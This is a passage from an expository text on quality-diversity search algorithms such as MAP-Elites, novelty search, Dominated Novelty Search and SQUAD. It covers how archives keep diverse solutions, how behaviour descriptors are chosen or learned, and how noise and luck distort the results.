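*Quality Diversity* describes a maze experiment whose map has 1,024 cells, one for each sequence of main directions a robot can face over five stretches of its run. A robot that reaches the goal scores 1,000, so the map's total score can reach 1,024,000. Most MAP-Elites runs scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but three scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 despite filling every cell. Many of the elites in those three runs drove around inside the trap near the start, facing the right directions in the right order. In the worst run, the average elite scored 411 out of 1,000.

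The QD-score also depends on where the fitness scale puts zero. A collection of the 10 solutions with fitness 90 scores 900, and a collection of the 40 with fitness 10 scores 400. Adding 100 to every fitness value changes the scores to 1,900 and 4,400, which reverses their order even though the solutions behave as before. Experimenters often need an offset like this, because a negative fitness would make a filled cell count for less than an empty one. With a large enough offset, the QD-score measures almost nothing but coverage. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in one of its tasks, where the two measures agreed to within one part in ten million.

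Mouret and Clune's measure of precision helps distinguish poor solutions in regions where better ones exist from those in regions where nothing better seems possible. For each filled cell, it divides the elite's fitness by the best fitness that any algorithm has found there, then averages the results. The comparison depends on the best search anyone has run, so a poor solution still gets the maximum score if no search has found a better one in its cell.

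### Archives with a minimum distance

An archive can require stored solutions to be a minimum distance apart instead of using cells. The limits of the behaviour space then don't have to be fixed in advance, so candidate d is no longer a problem. To let such an archive improve, Antoine Cully and Jean-Baptiste Mouret replaced a stored solution whenever the search found a better one of the same type. Under this rule, with a minimum distance of 1, b replaces a, then c and d enter, and then e replaces c. This leaves b, d and e in the archive.

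Cully and Demiris describe how this method produced a collection of gaits for a six-legged robot, covering every direction and a range of speeds. The descriptor was the robot's position after three seconds. Building the collection in a single run was at least five times faster than optimising each gait separately, and the gaits were about ten times more accurate. Gaits that would have failed for one target were useful starting points for another.

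Replacement by fitness alone can gradually remove the most extreme behaviours from a collection, even though each replacement improves fitness. Suppose the search finds a sixth candidate at 6.3 with a fitness of 9.5. It is 0.7 from d and fitter, so it replaces d, and the collection now ends at 6.3 instead of 7. Another at 5.6 with a fitness of 10 could move the end further in. This happened in the robot experiments, where slow gaits were easier to get right than fast ones or sharp turns. The improving archive had better gaits than the original novelty archive but covered less of the space.

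Cully and Demiris introduced a stricter replacement rule to prevent this erosion. In the version described in *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025), a newcomer that is too close to a stored solution must beat it on both fitness and novelty. This rule would reject the candidate at 6.3, which is nearer than d to the rest of the collection, but it would also reject a candidate at 6.9 with a fitness of 100. The distance threshold is also hard to choose, because the right value varies between tasks and can vary between regions of the same space.

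### Dominated Novelty Search

According to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, most quality-diversity algorithms share the MAP-Elites loop and differ only in how they generate new candidates. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead changed how candidates compete to be kept. Their algorithm pools the current population with its new offspring, scores every member, and keeps the highest scorers up to a fixed number, without using cells or a distance threshold.

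The score is the average distance from a solution to its k nearest neighbours among the solutions that are fitter than it is:

score(i) = (1/k) × [the sum of the distances from i to its k nearest fitter solutions]

If fewer than k solutions are fitter, the program averages over those that exist. If none is fitter, the score is infinite. A solution can therefore survive because few others are fitter or because it is far from every fitter solution. It is dropped if a fitter solution behaves in nearly the same way.

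With k = 1, each candidate's score is its distance to the nearest fitter candidate. Nothing is fitter than d, so its score is infinite. Only d is fitter than b, which scores 6.4. The nearest fitter candidate to e is b, giving a score of 2.3. Both a and c score 0.4, because a is close to b and c is close to e. With three places, the program keeps d, b and e. It reaches the same result if the candidates arrive one at a time. When d arrives fourth, the program removes a, which has fitness 5 but is only 0.4 from the fitter b. It keeps c, which has a fitness of only 1 but is 1.9 from its nearest fitter neighbour, until e arrives.

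When solutions tie, their scores depend on whether "fitter" includes equal fitness. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues count only strictly fitter solutions. On a pass-or-fail task, every solution that passes then has an infinite score, and the population could fill up with near-copies of one of them. Calamita and colleagues count solutions with "equal or higher" fitness, which makes tied solutions compete. But if their formula is taken literally, with k = 1, two identical solutions that share the highest fitness would each score zero, and the program could drop both. The two versions give the same result in the five-candidate example because no fitness values tie there.

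Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared the algorithm with three others on simulated walking robots, over 10 runs each. To score all four the same way, they sorted each population into a new grid with randomly placed cells. On a two-legged walker and on a four-legged robot among obstacles, the new algorithm beat MAP-Elites on both coverage and QD-score (p < 0.001). Both tasks rule out many behaviours, so some cells in a fixed grid can never be filled. On the four-legged robot without obstacles, where the grid fitted the task, the two algorithms performed about equally. The new algorithm beat a minimum-distance archive on all three tasks. It also beat MAP-Elites in mazes where the descriptor listed up to 30 positions along a robot's route, and it worked with descriptors that the program learned for itself.

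These results support the idea that the usual grid wastes effort when many of its cells are unreachable, but they do not show that the new rule gives good collections on every kind of task. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a difficult image task, in which the search has to produce pictures of a detective from a noir film that vary in seven respects, such as expression and hair colour. Dominated Novelty Search had the highest coverage of any method, at 10.2 per cent, but its QD-score was minus 11,270, because fitness could be negative in this task and the algorithm had filled its cells with pictures that matched the description badly. A version that also used the slope of the fitness function to improve its pictures still scored minus 6,810.

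### Scoring the collection as a whole

All the rules so far admit or reject one solution at a time. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, start from a score for the entire collection. They treat each solution as a lamp placed at its descriptor, with a brightness equal to its fitness. The light fades smoothly with distance, and the value at any point in behaviour space is the light from whichever lamp is brightest there:

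v(b) = the largest value, over all solutions n, of fₙ × exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²)

Here fₙ is the solution's fitness, bₙ is its descriptor, and σ controls how far the light spreads. The Soft QD score is the total of v over the behaviour space. Adding or improving a solution never lowers the score. As σ shrinks towards zero, the score approaches the ordinary QD-score on a very fine grid, apart from a constant factor.

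Because the total is difficult to compute, their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises an approximation. It adds up the fitness values and subtracts a penalty for every pair of solutions:

penalty(i, j) = √(fᵢ × fⱼ) × exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²)

The penalty is large when two good solutions behave alike. With γ = 1, candidates a and b have a penalty of 5.4, while c and e, which are just as close together, have a penalty of only 1.5. Poor solutions can therefore stay close together while they improve, and only have to spread out later. A larger γ extends the range of the penalty, which increases diversity and lowers average fitness.

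The collection of b, d and e scores almost exactly 20 by this formula. Adding a contributes 5 in fitness but 5.4 in penalties, so the total falls to 19.6. The exact Soft QD score would rise slightly, because at 0.2 on the behaviour scale a gives a light of 5 and b only 4.2. The approximation is therefore somewhat harsher on near-duplicates than the exact score.

SQUAD starts with a fixed number of random solutions and adjusts them all, step by step, in whatever direction raises the total, rather than choosing which ones to keep. To find that direction, it has to calculate how a small change in a solution affects both its fitness and its descriptor. That is possible for many image models, but not for a program that either runs or crashes. SQUAD outputs only the final population and keeps no archive of the behaviours the search passed through.

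On a task of building a target picture out of coloured circles, SQUAD's solutions had an average fitness of 83.4, against 74.8 for CMA-MAEGA, a strong method that also uses slopes but stores its results in cells. Coverage was nearly the same, at 5.7 and 5.9 per cent. On a task of generating pictures of a named actor with varied ages and hair lengths, SQUAD's QD-score was 13,410, against 8,700 for the next best method. On the detective task, the scores were 2,550 and 390.

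Lin and colleagues replace the continuous behaviour space with a large set of target behaviours, for example 10,000. A solution's value for a target is still its fitness, reduced according to its distance from that target. A small collection of solutions has to cover all the targets, and its score on each target is the value of its best solution for that target. This turns quality-diversity into multi-objective optimisation with one objective per target.

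If the collection is b, d and e, with γ = 1 again and targets at 1, 3 and 5, candidate b gives the first target a value of 6.8 and e gives the second 3.0. The best candidate for the third is d, which is two units away and gives it 0.2. One version of the method maximises the sum of these values, so it would still accept improvements to b. The other works on whichever target falls furthest short of its reference value, so if all the reference values were equal it would concentrate on the target at 5.

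Both versions worked well only after Lin and colleagues smoothed them. Smoothing gave every member of the collection some credit for every target, instead of crediting only the best member. On the circle task, it raised the worst-target version's QD-score from 64 to 5,678, above SQUAD's 5,086, although SQUAD's solutions were better on average. The smoothed versions also had the two highest QD-scores on the detective task, 3,080 and 2,950, but they were well behind SQUAD on the pictures of the actor. The ranking changes with the task and the measure, so the evidence does not favour either formulation overall.

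### Entering the collection and staying there

An archive can grow without becoming more diverse. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a language model compares each new entry with its nearest neighbours and decides whether it is novel enough to store. The archive grew throughout the run, but the average distance between pairs of entries, which was the measure of diversity, changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. The later entries were probably distinct ideas within a region that the archive already spanned, and such entries need not raise the average. For example, two entries at 0 and 10 are 10 apart, and adding one at 5 lowers the average to 6.7. The lack of change therefore shows that the search had stopped expanding the region it covered, but does not prove that the later entries were redundant.

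Solutions can also enter and soon disappear. In MAP-Elites, an elite is replaced only when a fitter solution lands in its cell. Dominated Novelty Search rescores the whole pool every generation, so a newcomer elsewhere in the behaviour space can displace a solution. In November 2026, Calamita and colleagues used this algorithm to study which solutions last. They ran it for 10,000 generations on a simulated arm and two walking robots, with 256 new candidates per generation and room for 256, 1,024 or 4,096 solutions. They recorded up to twelve properties of each parent, then checked whether its offspring entered the collection and whether they were still there 1,000 generations later.

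With 1,024 places, several properties correlated in opposite directions with entering the collection and staying in it. The clearest example was lineage depth, the number of reproductive steps between a solution and its first ancestor. Parents with short lineages were more likely to have offspring that entered the collection, while parents with long lineages were more likely to have offspring that lasted. For the four-legged robot with 4,096 places, a parent with lasting offspring had a longer lineage than a parent without them about 70 per cent of the time. With 256 places, where solutions replaced each other much faster, the figure was about 60 per cent.

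Choosing more parents with long lineages did not help. On the four-legged robot, the QD-score was 3.13 million when selection favoured long lineages, 3.125 million when it favoured short ones, and 3.156 million when it was random. The differences were within the normal variation between runs. A mild preference for fitter parents made no difference either, but a strong one did a lot of damage. With 4,096 places in the collection, it cut the QD-score by 64 per cent and coverage from almost 100 per cent to 52 per cent, while the best fitness hardly changed. A long lineage may simply be a sign that a family has spent a long time in a stable part of the behaviour space, rather than something that makes its offspring better.

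Calamita and colleagues also changed the survival rule by mixing in each solution's distance from a record of past candidates, which is close to what novelty search measures. Results worsened as they gave this distance more weight. When it replaced the original score completely, the QD-score fell to between 61 and 79 per cent of its former value, depending on the task. The loss again came from coverage, not fitness. For this algorithm and these three tasks, at least, distance from past candidates worked less well than distance from fitter solutions for building a varied collection.

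## Choosing what counts as a difference in behaviour

Every rule for storing diverse solutions depends on a distance between descriptors. Someone must first choose the descriptor, and that choice determines what the search can treat as new. Lehman and Stanley write that the novelty measure biases the search, though differently from a fitness function, and that it must capture the kinds of behaviour the experimenter hopes to tell apart. They chose final position for the maze because they cared about reaching a place, not how the robot drove there.

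### More detail, less detail and the wrong detail

To find out how much this choice matters, Lehman and Stanley reran novelty search in the harder maze with other descriptors, 40 runs for each.

Lehman and Stanley first made the descriptor more detailed. They recorded the robot's position 200 times during a trial, which gave a list of 400 numbers, and the number of possible behaviours grows exponentially with the length of the list. The search still solved the maze with no significant loss of speed, although it could have kept finding new ways to meander. They again attribute this to NEAT starting with small networks, because aimless wandering usually requires a complicated one. If they are right, the result may not hold for a method that starts with large networks.

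Next they made the descriptor less detailed by laying a grid over the maze and giving every robot that stopped in the same square the same descriptor. They tried 24 grids, the coarsest with only four squares, and allowed 500,000 evaluations per run, twice the original limit. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze. The four-by-four grid was the slowest, needing 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as exact positions.

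Finally, they used fitness itself as the descriptor, so a robot counted as novel if few earlier robots had stopped at the same distance from the goal. This version solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 39 for novelty search using final positions and 3 for selection by fitness (the paper gives 4 elsewhere).

These results depend on which robots the descriptor groups together. The amount of detail cannot explain them, because fitness can take a vast number of values and the four-by-four grid has only 16. A grid square groups robots that stopped near each other, whereas a fitness value groups all the robots that stopped at the same distance from the goal, which may include one in the cul-de-sac and one on the open route. Once the search has filled the cul-de-sac, the robot on the open route no longer counts as new, although it is the stepping stone to the goal.

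Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging behaviours does harm when it hides stepping stones, and probably helps when the differences are irrelevant to the goal. This advice is sensible but hard to follow. An experimenter can see from a map of the maze that position matters, but on an unsolved problem, knowing which differences are irrelevant takes some knowledge of the solution.

### When new behaviour tends to be better behaviour

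Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015), in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, studied how the results of quality-diversity algorithms depend on the alignment between descriptor and quality. *Quality Diversity* defines this alignment as the degree to which finding novelty tends to lead to higher fitness. (This is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human intentions.) In a maze, a robot's final position is highly aligned with quality, since a robot that keeps finding new places to stop will eventually stop at the goal. The number of legs on a simulated creature is not highly aligned with how well it walks, since adding legs does not in itself improve its walking.

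Nobody can measure alignment precisely before running a search, but *Quality Diversity* gives two signs of it. One is that each behaviour goes with a narrow range of fitness values, as each final position in a maze does. The other is that neighbouring regions of the behaviour space have similar best fitness. Most published applications use descriptors without these properties, because the variety people want is usually not the kind that leads to success.

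The paper then tests whether such descriptors still work when the task is hard. The aim was to find robots that varied in their sequence of main directions, the same sequence that defined the 1,024-cell maze map in the previous section. A robot can produce any of these sequences without getting near the goal. Fifteen versions of the algorithms used this direction descriptor, final position, both, or fitness alone. Each version had 20 runs in each of three mazes, with 250,000 evaluations per run in the small maze and a million in the two large ones. The large mazes, called gauntlets, had a strict time limit and four routes to the goal, each a chain of smaller mazes about as hard as Lehman and Stanley's.

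The researchers computed the QD-score over the 1,024 direction sequences, whichever descriptor drove the search. For this score, they measured fitness as the distance left to travel along the corridors, which was not available to any algorithm during the search.

In the small maze, the best versions of searching by direction came close to the maximum score, and searching by final position did clearly worse. In the easier gauntlet, the two approaches were about equal. In the harder gauntlet, searching by final position produced a better collection of driving directions than searching by direction did. The runs that searched by direction improved quickly at first and then levelled off at a low score.

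The gap was wider when the researchers counted only progress towards the goal. In both gauntlets, every direction-driven version did worse than plain selection by fitness (p < 0.05), and in the harder one only one direction-driven version reached the goal, with two solutions in 20 runs. Every version that used final position beat selection by fitness (p < 0.001). The researchers chose not to correct for the number of comparisons, so the p < 0.05 result deserves some caution. Even so, rewarding difference clearly does not get a search out of a trap unless the kind of difference rewarded is related to progress towards the goal.

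Their remedy is to drive the search with two descriptors at once. The most consistent version used Pareto ranking to combine three scores for each robot: the novelty of its final position, the novelty of its direction sequence, and the share of robots with similar direction sequences that it beat on fitness. This version was among the best in all three mazes. In the harder gauntlet, it tied for first with local competition driven by final position (p = 0.163) and reached high scores sooner.

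Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality*, present this as a way to pursue any kind of diversity without losing the ability to solve hard problems. The gauntlet results suggest some loss. In the harder gauntlet, novelty search and local competition driven by final position alone got further through the maze than any version that used both descriptors (p < 0.05).

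The remedy also requires finding an aligned descriptor. *Quality Diversity* suggests testing a candidate by running novelty search on it alone and checking that it beats selection by fitness. This test takes a whole extra search and is easy to pass. Fitness used as a descriptor passes it, with 11 solved runs against 3, and also shows both signs of alignment perfectly, yet it failed in most runs because it did not distinguish the stepping stones from other behaviours. A good descriptor therefore has to be related to fitness and also distinguish behaviours that lead to different outcomes.

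### A robot that turns on the spot

Huber, Helenon and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity under Sparse Interaction and Sparse Reward*, turned alignment into a formal condition. Let G be the part of the behaviour space where fitness exceeds the level needed for success. The behaviour space is aligned with the task if

P(the search finds a solution in G within n evaluations) → 1 as n → ∞

The reasoning relies on the claim by Doncieux and colleagues that novelty search eventually covers all achievable behaviours evenly. If the descriptor is the robot's final position, covering them all includes reaching the goal. This isn't guaranteed if the descriptor is the direction the robot faces at the end, because the robot can produce every possible value by turning on the spot at the start of the maze.

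The example is clearer than the definition. Because the definition allows unlimited evaluations, it gives no indication of how long a real search will take. Taken literally, it is also too easy to meet, because random sampling will eventually succeed with any descriptor if each genome drawn has some fixed chance of success. The definition separates good descriptors from bad ones only if the guarantee has to come from covering the behaviour space. *Quality Diversity* gives a looser definition that treats alignment as a matter of degree, which is more useful to an engineer who can run only a fixed number of evaluations.

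Huber and colleagues needed the concept because they were teaching simulated robot arms to grasp objects, a task where they argue misalignment is unavoidable. A grasp succeeded if the hand held the object off the table for ten time steps. A descriptor taken directly from that condition would record the position and orientation of both hand and object at every step, which takes 12 numbers per step and 120 in total. Quality-diversity algorithms usually work with descriptors of fewer than ten numbers.

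They settled for a descriptor of three numbers, the position of the hand when it first touches the object. This is easy to understand, but touching every point on a mug does not guarantee a firm grip, and a trial in which the arm misses the mug has no descriptor at all. Still, versions of MAP-Elites that chose successful grasps as parents first produced large collections of good ones, and clearly beat the other methods among the 15 tested. A misaligned descriptor can evidently work if something else, in this case a check for success, guides the search.

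Huber and colleagues also distinguish between driving descriptors, which help a search discover solutions, and describing descriptors, which help people tell the solutions apart. Every descriptor does some of both, but one that helps the search a lot is often poor at showing people how the solutions differ.

*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* tries to get both by having a language model write several descriptors. The model lists what to measure and when to measure it, and the program keeps a separate grid for each pairing of a measurement with a moment. On four simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and turning on a tap, this found more successful movements than a single descriptor written by an expert. The researchers think the expert's descriptors were better suited to describing movements than to driving the search for them, and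 expect them to reach similar coverage in longer runs. They did not test several expert descriptors together, so the advantage may come from the number of descriptors rather than from the language model. The model could only choose among positions, orientations, joint angles and contacts, so two grasps that differed only in how hard the hand squeezed would probably count as the same.

### What hand-written descriptors leave out

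A hand-written descriptor has the advantage that people know what it means and can usually state its gaps easily. For example, Grillotti and Cully (2021) point out in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* that if an experimenter describes a pushed object by its final position, the algorithm will look for different end points and may reach them all by similar paths.

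Omissions are harder to detect from the finished collection. Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, used MAP-Elites to search for synthetic sounds. Their hand-picked descriptor had two numbers, spectral slope and spectral rolloff, which summarise how a sound's energy is spread over low and high frequencies. They chose this pair by checking which measures varied most and overlapped least across about 290,000 recorded sounds. The alternative was a descriptor that the program computed from 96 audio features and recomputed regularly during the search.

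The hand-picked descriptor filled 89 per cent of the grid, compared with 44 per cent for the computed one. But when Jónsson and colleagues measured the average distance between stored sounds using all 96 features, it was only 0.15 for the hand-picked descriptor and 0.51 for the computed one, so the sounds in the fuller grid were more alike by this measure. The comparison somewhat favours the computed descriptor, which is a compressed version of the same 96 features. Still, it shows that high coverage is not evidence of variety in anything the descriptor leaves out.

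The definition of quality also affected diversity. At first, fitness was a sound's similarity to one reference recording. When Jónsson and colleagues instead compared each sound with the nearest of many recordings, while still using the computed descriptor, the diversity measure rose to about 0.8. Rewarding similarity to a single recording had probably made the sounds in different cells more alike.

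### Learning the descriptor from data

Grillotti and Cully's method, AURORA, learns a descriptor from raw sensor data such as camera images or the full path of an object. It trains an encoder, a program that compresses the data into a few numbers while keeping as much information as possible, and uses those numbers as the descriptor. As the search finds new behaviours, AURORA retrains the encoder on them and recalculates the descriptor of every stored solution. It retrains often at first, for example after 10, 30, 60 and 100 rounds, and less often later.

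On three simulated robot tasks, AURORA produced collections about as good as those from hand-written descriptors, and its solutions varied in more respects. But the encoder can only use what the sensors record, and it keeps whatever helps to reconstruct the data, which may not be what matters for the task. A large change in the background of an image could affect the descriptor more than a small crack in the object. The descriptor's numbers also have no fixed meaning, since a new run can give the same behaviour different numbers.

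A more principled approach starts from everything a controller does. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, describe a controller by how often it takes each action in each situation:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [the sum over time steps t of γᵗ × P(the robot is in state s and takes action a at step t)]

γ is a number slightly below 1, so early steps count for more than later ones. If the controller fully observes its situation and has no memory, ρ captures its behaviour in every state it visits. Since ρ is far too large to use directly, AutoQD converts it into a long list of numbers, and controllers that behave similarly get similar lists. It then reduces each list to the few combinations of those numbers that vary most among the stored controllers.

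In this last step AutoQD gives fitter controllers more weight, so a difference that shows up mainly among poor performers has little effect on the descriptor. This makes sense for finding good walkers, but it puts a value judgement into a method that is supposed to need no human definition of diversity. The experimenter also sets how close two situations must be to count as similar.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with hand-written descriptors on six simulated movement tasks, with three runs each. AutoQD had the higher QD-score on all six, even though the score was calculated with the hand-written descriptors, which should have favoured them. On a four-legged robot, AutoQD scored 3.6 million and the hand-written descriptors scored 1.8 million. AURORA scored below the hand-written descriptors on five of the six tasks, a worse result than Grillotti and Cully had reported. The two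 teams used different tasks and underlying search algorithms, so their results do not strictly conflict, but they make it hard to say whether learned descriptors are generally better or worse than hand-written ones.

On one two-legged walker, AutoQD put too much weight on the foot joints and missed gaits that lift the whole leg, and the hand-written descriptor gave a more diverse collection. On another robot, AutoQD found many ways of sliding forwards with tiny joint movements, which differed by its own measure but were slow. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis add that a descriptor with few dimensions can concentrate the search on stable, simple behaviour.

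A third kind of learning changes what the search can produce instead of how it measures difference. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* uses a model, trained in advance on recordings of varied behaviour, to turn a list of 50 numbers into a working controller. The search mutates those 50 numbers instead of about 20,000 network weights. On the hardest navigation and object-handling tasks, searches over network weights found almost nothing, while this method still found good and varied solutions.

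The descriptor in this method is still written by hand, so its usual gaps remain. The pretrained model adds another gap, because the search cannot find behaviour that the model cannot produce. An empty cell may mean only that the training recordings contained nothing similar. Recordings of random exploration gave better results than recordings of experts, who tend to show a narrower range of behaviour.

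### Learning the descriptor from judgements of similarity

People often find it easier to say which things are alike than to explain why. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, build a descriptor from such answers. Their method presents three solutions and asks which two are most similar and which two are most different. It then trains a neural network to place the similar pair close together and the different pair far apart. If solutions 1 and 2 are the similar pair and 1 and 3 the different pair, training tries to raise

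P = exp(λ × s₁₂) / [exp(λ × s₁₂) + exp(λ × s₁₃)]

where s₁₂ and s₁₃ are the similarities between the descriptors that the network currently assigns, and λ controls how sharply P responds. With λ at 5, equal similarities give P = 0.5, while similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.98.

Despite the title, a program rather than people answered the questions in these experiments, using a fixed rule based on the fraction of time each of a robot's feet touched the ground. After 25,000 sets of three, the network identified both pairs correctly 56, 66, 72 and 31 per cent of the time on four simulated robots. Guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time, since three pairs can be ranked in six ways. A descriptor learned without any feedback scored between 17 and 37 per cent, so the answers helped.

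The learned descriptor still only roughly matched the rule. When MAP-Elites used the rule itself, its QD-score was on average about 2.5 times as high. Better agreement with the judge did not always give a better collection. On one robot, a simpler version of the method identified both pairs 35 per cent of the time and reached a QD-score of 1.37 million. The version that identified both pairs 56 per cent of the time reached 0.85 million.

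These results show that the method can partly recover a simple, consistent rule, but not that it can capture what people mean by "different". Real judges get tired and disagree with each other, and Wang and colleagues leave the problem of differing preferences to future work. Judges can also compare only what they are shown, so somebody watching videos of two walking robots would not know that one was overloading a motor.

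### Different solutions with the same descriptor

When a descriptor leaves out a difference, the algorithm may discard the better solution. Suppose two gaits keep each foot on the ground for the same share of the time. One covers 10 metres but overheats a knee motor, while the other covers 9.8 metres and keeps the motor cool. If the descriptor records only foot contact and fitness is distance, both gaits belong in the same cell, and MAP-Elites keeps the one that overheats the motor and discards the safer one.

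Adding motor temperature to the descriptor would let the grid keep both gaits, but a grid can handle only a few such additions. The experimenter has to leave out most differences and can include only those somebody has thought of.

Some differences in behaviour do not appear in the trial. Two controllers that move identically on a dry floor have the same descriptor under any method that records only that trial, but they may move differently on a wet one. Even AutoQD's detailed description of behaviour covers only the situations a controller has encountered.

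Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested their collections by changing the friction in a simulated walking task after the search had finished. They counted the controllers that kept at least 70 per cent of the best original performance. A variant of AURORA had many such controllers at moderate friction, but AutoQD had more at high friction. The original trials all used the same floor, so they could not have revealed this difference. An experimenter who cares about slippery floors has to include them in the trials and record enough about each trial to distinguish the controllers that cope from those that fall.

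## Useful behaviour and merely unusual behaviour

Psychologists who study creativity face a similar problem with people's ideas, since a new idea can be worthless. Most of them therefore require a creative product to be both new and either useful or otherwise valuable. Scholars usually trace this definition to Morris Stein in 1953. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, Simonton (2012) describes it as by far the most common one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many think Immanuel Kant anticipated it when he wrote in 1790 that there can be "original nonsense", though some scholars dispute this reading.

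The philosopher Margaret Boden adds surprise as a third condition. She also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. A novelty score compares a behaviour only with the program's record of its own search, so it measures neither kind of newness. A high-scoring robot may be doing what robots did in many earlier runs.

Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, note that psychologists widely accept the two conditions but have trouble turning them into a score. They propose a weighted geometric mean, which for originality O and effectiveness E has the form

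score = Oʷ × E¹⁻ʷ

where w, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of originality. Suppose w is 0.5 and both qualities run from 0 to 10. An idea with 10 for originality and 0 for effectiveness scores 0, while an idea with 5 for each scores 5. A simple average would give both ideas 5, which would let enough originality make up for a complete lack of use.

Multiplying makes sense for judging finished work, but it could ruin a search. In the room with seven lights, every robot that failed had a fitness of zero, so each new combination of lights would have scored zero, including the combinations that led to the solution. A search has to distinguish what is useful now from what becomes useful later.

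### Four properties

A behaviour is unusual if it is rare or far from other behaviours in behaviour space. It is useful now if its fitness is high, and useful later if it is a stepping stone from which further search can reach something valuable. It is interesting if a person who sees it wants to understand it or do something with it.

The maze from the first section, with its dead end near the goal and the same fitness values, shows how a behaviour can have one of these properties without the other.

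| Robot | Unusual | Useful now | Useful later | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to reach the bend on the open route | yes | no (120) | yes | to someone who knows the way through |
| Hundredth to reach the end of the cul-de-sac | no | yes (260) | no | no |
| First to reach the goal | yes | yes (300) | perhaps, in a harder maze | yes |
| Thousandth to reach the goal | no | yes (300) | perhaps, in a harder maze | no |

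The robot in the cul-de-sac counts as useful now only because the fitness measure is poor. The last two rows describe the same achievement, which stopped being unusual because other robots repeated it.

A program can calculate how unusual a behaviour is from the descriptor and the archive, and it can measure fitness in a trial. But a behaviour's later usefulness depends on descendants that do not exist yet, and how interesting it is depends on the observer. Quality-diversity algorithms use fitness but, according to *Quality Diversity*, they treat every region of the behaviour space as equally important. People rarely value them all equally. The owner of a walking robot probably cares more about walking forwards than about the best way to shuffle backwards in a tight circle, yet each may fill one cell.

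### New places that lead nowhere

In an enclosed maze, a robot that stops somewhere new has usually got round another wall, so unusual behaviour tends to be useful later. Lehman and Stanley tested what happens without this enclosure by removing two outer walls of their harder maze, which let robots drive out into a large empty area. Novelty search had solved the enclosed maze in nearly every run, but it solved the open one in only 5 of 100 runs. Selection by fitness solved the open maze in 2 of 100, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

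Novelty is easy to produce on open ground. If a robot drives 300 units in a straight line, a turn of two degrees at the start moves its end point by about 10 units. Another two degrees moves it to another new place, but the robot learns nothing about avoiding walls. Inside the maze, getting 10 units further may take a well-timed turn that few mutations produce, yet the novelty score rewards both changes equally.

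Fitness did just as badly, so the result does not favour it, but it does limit what we can conclude about novelty from the enclosed maze. Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble in pattern classification, where a program sorts items such as images into categories, because no walls or laws of physics limit the possible answers. With two categories and 1,000 images, a program can give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sets of answers, nearly all of them useless.

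Walls solve the problem only temporarily. If novelty search continues after a robot has reached the goal, it keeps producing robots that stop at slightly different points. Lehman and Stanley observe that each of these could count as a new ability, since stopping at exactly that point is a task like any other. The networks might grow more complex as the simple ways of stopping somewhere new run out. But Lehman and Stanley concede that a human observer would find the result underwhelming, because the robot still just drives through the maze and stops.

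This concession weakens another proposal in the same paper, that open-endedness can simply mean the continual production of novelty. A robot that kept stopping at new coordinates forever would meet that definition. Lehman and Stanley leave the gap between complex behaviour and interesting behaviour to future research.

### Noise as a source of novelty

Random noise is an even easier source of novelty than open ground. The best-known example comes from curiosity-driven learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error and earns a reward when it makes a bad prediction about what it will see next. Bad predictions are meant to show where the agent still has something to learn. But an agent in front of random static will always predict badly, because static has no pattern to learn.

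Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this in 2018 by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal when the runs were long enough.

Later that year, Burda and other colleagues published a method in which the agent, instead of predicting the next image, tries to reproduce the output of a fixed random network for the image it is already seeing, much as in the archive-free novelty score of Salehi and colleagues. A picture that keeps coming back soon stops earning a reward, even if its timing is unpredictable, but static that never repeats may still earn one. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding a fall in prediction error rather than the error itself. Pure static offers no lasting improvement, but the agent then has to distinguish real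 improvement from fluctuations in the error.

Novelty search and MAP-Elites compare descriptors rather than predictions, but descriptors can be noisy too. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, cite a finding by Engebraaten and colleagues that MAP-Elites favours solutions whose behaviour varies a lot from trial to trial, because such solutions easily spread into several cells.

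Suppose a clumsy controller makes a robot stumble to a random place, and the robot is equally likely to end up in any of 20 cells on the map. If the search tests 60 near-copies of this controller, they will land in about 19 of the 20 cells on average. If those cells were empty, the map will now seem to contain 19 ways of moving. If someone then tests each copy many times and files it by its average position, nearly all of them will belong in or around the same central cell.

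### Elites kept through luck

A high fitness score can also be due to luck. MAP-Elites normally tests each solution once and keeps that score. Suppose a controller's true average fitness is 50, and single trials have a standard deviation of 10. After 100 near-copies of it have landed in a cell, the best recorded score will be about 75. A clearly better controller, with a true average of 60, has only about a 7 per cent chance of beating that score in its one trial.

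Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, describe how this can escalate. When a solution gets a lucky evaluation, only a luckier one can displace it, so the recorded fitness values become more and more unrealistic. Luck can also destroy diversity. In their example, a sensor wrongly records a four-legged gait as a three-legged one. The misfiled gait is faster than any real three-legged gait, so it takes over the cell, and the collection ends up with no three-legged gait.

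Researchers measure the damage by retesting every stored solution many times. They then build a corrected archive by placing each solution in the cell that matches its typical behaviour, where it competes on its typical fitness.

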